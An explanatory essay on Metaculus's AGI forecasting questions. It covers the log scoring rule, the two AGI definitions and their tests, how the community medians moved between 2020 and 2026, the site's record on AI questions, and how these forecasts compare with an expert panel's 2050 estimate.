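Anyone can make forecasts on Metaculus. Users give a probability for a yes-or-no question, and for a question about a date they draw a curve showing how likely they think each date is. The community prediction is the median of these forecasts, with recent ones counting for more. Written criteria determine when each question resolves and what the answer is. After a question resolves, the site scores everyone who took part.

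A scoring rule must give users their best expected score when they report the probability they actually believe. Suppose a user thinks an event is 80 per cent likely, and her score is the probability she gave to the actual outcome. If she reports 80 per cent, her expected score is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68. If she reports 100 per cent, her expected score is 0.80, so she does better by exaggerating.

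Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains how logarithms solve this problem. On a yes-or-no question, the basic score is

100 × (log₂ p + 1),

where p is the probability the user gave to what actually happened. A forecast of 50 per cent always scores 0, and a correct forecast made with certainty would score 100. The table shows what the same user can expect if she really believes the event is 80 per cent likely.

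| Her forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | +38 | −51 | +20 |
| 80% | +68 | −132 | +28 |
| 95% | +93 | −332 | +8 |
| 98% | +97 | −464 | −15 |

A forecaster maximizes her expected score by stating her real belief, whatever it is. If she believes the probability is q and states p, her expected score rises and falls with q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero only when p equals q. When she forecasts a date, her score depends on the logarithm of the height of her probability curve on the date the event happened, so a narrow curve raises her score a lot if it is centered near that date and lowers it a lot if it is far away.

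Metaculus averages each score from a question's opening to its planned closing date. If the question resolves early, the remaining time counts as zero. This stops people from exploiting the timing, but it leaves little reward for forecasting AGI well. The site's main AGI questions opened in 2020 and close around 2200. If one of them resolved in November 2030, it would have been open for only about ten of its 180 years, and a forecaster would receive about 6 per cent of her average score over that time.

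### Two definitions of AGI

Metaculus has two main AGI questions, which ask when someone will publicly announce the first "weakly general" and the first "general" AI system. Each requires a single system to pass four tests. The wording used here for the weak question comes from an early version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. The wording for the general question comes from a copy on Manifold, a play-money betting site, titled *When will the first general AI system be devised*.

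| | Weak question | General question |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which expert questioning is meant to expose the machine |
| Language or knowledge | Score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd problems, which ask what an ambiguous word refers to | Average at least 90% on a set of exam questions in many subjects, compiled by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues |
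| Problem-solving | Match the top quarter of students in the maths section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, from images of the pages and after training on fewer than ten SAT papers | Solve at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a collection called APPS, with one attempt at each |
| Action | Learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms, after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model Ferrari, or something similar, from written instructions |

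In a Turing test, judges try to tell a machine from a person by talking to both. The system must also be unified, meaning that it can, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam question or say what it is doing as it builds the car. The general question originally also required at least 75 per cent in every exam subject, but that condition was gone by March 2026, according to a copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*.

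Either question can resolve through a demonstration or a credible statement by the developers that their system could pass. The general question can also resolve by a majority vote of its author and two AI experts he chooses. The early version of the weak question allows the same kind of vote if people disagree about whether a system qualifies.

These definitions differ greatly from what most people mean by AGI. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected a machine that would "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics", according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* Tegmark compares AGI with a well-educated person, and Aguirre's "full" AGI must match top experts. Neither Metaculus question requires a system to keep a job, finish a month-long project or discover anything. But the general question does require manual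 skill, so a system that did every office job but couldn't use a screwdriver wouldn't resolve it.

### How the medians moved

The figures for 2020, 2022 and spring 2023 come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, the 2021 figure from Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), and the September 2023 figures from Tegmark and Omohundro. The March 2026 figure comes from Longterm Wiki's copy, and the others come from Metaculus pages saved at the time.

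| Date of forecast | Weak question | General question |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | not yet open |
| February 2021 | 2036 | – |
| Early 2022 | October 2042 | mid-2057 |
| Spring 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| September 2023 | 2027 | 2032 |
| July 2025 | May 2027 | – |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| March 2026 | – | September 2032 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
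| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The big drop came between early 2022 and spring 2023, when the general median fell by about 26 years. The Decoder attributes it mainly to progress in language models, which is plausible because ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out in that period. The number of forecasters on the weak question also grew, from about 20 at first to 747 by spring 2023, so its early medians reflect the views of a very small group.

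For a year after July 2025, the weak median moved later but stayed about two years ahead. This can happen without anyone changing their mind about AI. If people think there is a 3 per cent chance each month that a system will qualify, the median is always about 23 months away, so the median date moves a month later for every month that no system qualifies.

Between July and October 2026, the weak median moved almost a year earlier and the general median about two years earlier. No single announcement explains this, but AI had been improving quickly. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster's August essay in Telling the Future, noted that language models could now solve important open problems in mathematics. The crowd seems to have been slow to react. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, tracked well-known individuals' timelines and found that everyone who revised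 theirs between January and April 2026 had moved to an earlier date.

The medians also don't show how uncertain forecasters are. In late October 2026, according to Metaculus, the middle half of the general forecast ran from March 2028 to October 2036. A quarter of the probability in the weak forecast fell before 23 September 2026, which had already passed. Some users had probably not updated their forecasts. Others may have thought that an existing system would qualify, because the answer will be the date when the developers first described the system, even if the ruling comes later.

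### The record on questions about AI

Forecasters often measure accuracy on yes-or-no questions with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where 1 means that the event happened and 0 that it didn't. Lower is better. By early 2023, Metaculus's community prediction had averaged 0.126 on all questions but 0.237 on questions about AI, hardly better than the 0.25 that someone would score by always saying 50 per cent.

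Metaculus found a somewhat better score, 0.207, in its own analysis of AI questions. The community did better still on AI questions about dates and quantities, with an average error of 0.096 on a similar scale, compared with 0.172 for a flat guess. Metaculus argued that this result was unlikely to be luck.

A tournament on AI progress had similar results. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had resolved, according to *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*. About 70 per cent of the site's combined forecasts beat a guess that treated all outcomes as equally likely, but they did worse than the site's forecasts usually do. Open Philanthropy reports an average score of 0.70, where zero is chance, compared with 2.17 for all the site's resolved questions about dates and quantities.

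The record is also incomplete. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* reports that the author of many AI questions said he would resolve up to 40 overdue ones within weeks. Eighteen months later, he had not. If the missing questions differ from the resolved ones, perhaps because they concern things that failed to happen, the scores are misleading.

Forecasters' errors have also not been stable enough to correct for. A 2021 analysis of 64 resolved questions found weak signs that forecasters had expected AI to progress faster than it did. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that over the previous 18 months superforecasters and the general public had greatly underestimated progress, and AI experts had somewhat underestimated it. Todd studied different people, but using the 2021 result to move forecasts later would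 probably have made them worse.

### Why a good short-range record says little about AGI

A forecaster can predict AI's test scores for the next year well and still be wrong by decades about when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with people who expected it later, and found that the two groups predicted 2025's results about equally well. Someone may expect rapid gains on tests and still think AGI is far away because they doubt the tests measure what matters.

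Waiting doesn't settle the matter quickly either. Suppose Ann thinks there is an even chance of AGI within four years, and Bob thinks the same for 24 years. If each assumes a constant annual chance, a year without AGI has a probability of 84 per cent on Ann's view and 97 per cent on Bob's, so it favours Bob's view by a factor of only 1.16. Even four such years would favour it by less than two to one.

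AI forecasters face the same difficulty. On 5 September 2026 an AI system won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In February, Metaculus (2026) had projected that AI would overtake its community by April and its professional forecasters by mid-2027. Telling the Future, whose author works with one of the AI entrants, compares such results to exhibition matches, because people and machines do not compete under strict conditions.

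Cup questions resolve within months. Developers can improve an AI forecaster by repeatedly asking it to predict a past event using only the information available beforehand, but they can't do this for the arrival of AGI, which hasn't happened yet. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that researchers still don't know how much these systems' skill declines on less conventional questions. About a year earlier, the systems had done much worse when asked what would follow if some other event happened, which is what a government considering a ban needs to know.

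### A panel that says 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the 2022 tournament on extinction risk, surveyed a panel of experts and superforecasters between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The experts' median date for AGI was 2050, about 18 years later than the general median on Metaculus that July.

Part of the gap comes from the definition. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article on AI forecasts, describes the institute's standard as AI that outperforms the top tenth of professionals in 90 per cent of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. That is much harder to achieve than answering exam questions and solving short programming problems, but easier in one respect, because it doesn't require a robot that can assemble a model car.

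The panel's date of 2050 also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median member gave that an 80 per cent chance. The chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore roughly half of 80 per cent, or 40 per cent, so the date by which AGI is more likely than not must be later than 2050. The Metaculus forecast does not assume that AGI arrives before 2100.

It is hard to say how much of the gap would remain if both groups answered the same question. Todd's results suggest that the panel's date is too late, because superforecasters and experts have both been underestimating AI. But he mostly scored progress on narrower tasks, and the last tenth of professional work may prove much harder than the rest. The simplest test would be to give the institute's definition to Metaculus users and the Metaculus definitions to the panel.

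### Criticisms and replies

People choose whether to forecast AGI on Metaculus, and those who think it is near have more reason to take an interest. Aguirre told Filan that people in AI safety take the forecasts seriously because the site has a track record and its users are knowledgeable and think carefully. But he also distinguishes noise from systematic error, and having 1,800 forecasters reduces only the noise. If enthusiasts lean towards early dates, recruiting more of them won't correct the lean, and nobody can measure it until the question resolves. In Epoch AI's comparison, people who expect AGI soon were no worse than others at forecasting 2025, which partly answers this concern.

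Forecasters may also copy one another. A newer version of Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* says that a user could get decent scores by repeating the community prediction, which is why many tournament questions hide it at first. The weak AGI question seems to have hidden it for only two days in January 2020, so nearly everyone since has been able to see the median before answering. Copying is sensible for a user with no special knowledge, but it means that 1,800 forecasts contain far fewer than 1,800 independent opinions. Copying has not stopped the forecast from moving by decades.

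A system might pass all four tests without being what anyone means by AGI. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a tiny play-money market, traders put the chance of this at 76 per cent for the general question. On the weak question, a system might fail despite being capable enough, because its developers would have to show that it had seen fewer than ten SAT papers. They could hardly do that for a language model trained on much of the public internet, however good it was at maths. Metaculus has partly addressed these problems by renaming the weak question, which was originally about "Artificial General Intelligence" without qualification.

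The best reply is that a flawed definition is better than none. Lee points out that the *State of AI Report*, an annual review by an investor, predicted "AGI 2027" in October 2026 without defining AGI, so nobody will be able to tell whether it was right. Aguirre told Filan that turning a vague worry into a precise question had been more valuable than the forecasts, and that Metaculus had been of "surprisingly little" use to FLI. He made an exception for AGI, because people working on AI safety would plan differently for 2030 than for 2035.

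That exception matters because Aguirre has an interest in the answer. He leads FLI, which wants governments to act urgently, and FLI's chair has cited the medians to show that AGI may be near. Aguirre also wrote the weak question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), which lists its author as "Anthony". Under its original rules, he and two experts of his choice would decide any dispute about whether AGI had arrived. An outside panel would be better. There is no sign that he has influenced the forecasts, though, and the weak question's median moved later for most of the year in which FLI was gathering signatures for a prohibition.

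Selective quotation is a more realistic danger. Metaculus forecasters also put the chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI at 1 per cent, and anyone who cites the site's dates as a reason for alarm ought to mention this. That figure comes from only 168 forecasters, compared with about 1,900 for the general question, and it is probably too low because nobody could earn points for correctly predicting extinction.

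The case for urgency can rest on the earlier dates in the forecast rather than the median. In October 2026 the community gave general AI a one-in-four chance of arriving by March 2028, 17 months later. Negotiating a treaty could easily take longer than that, so a government that took this chance seriously would have reason to start at once. If the panel's 2050 is more accurate, there may be time for a campaign as slow as Pugwash.
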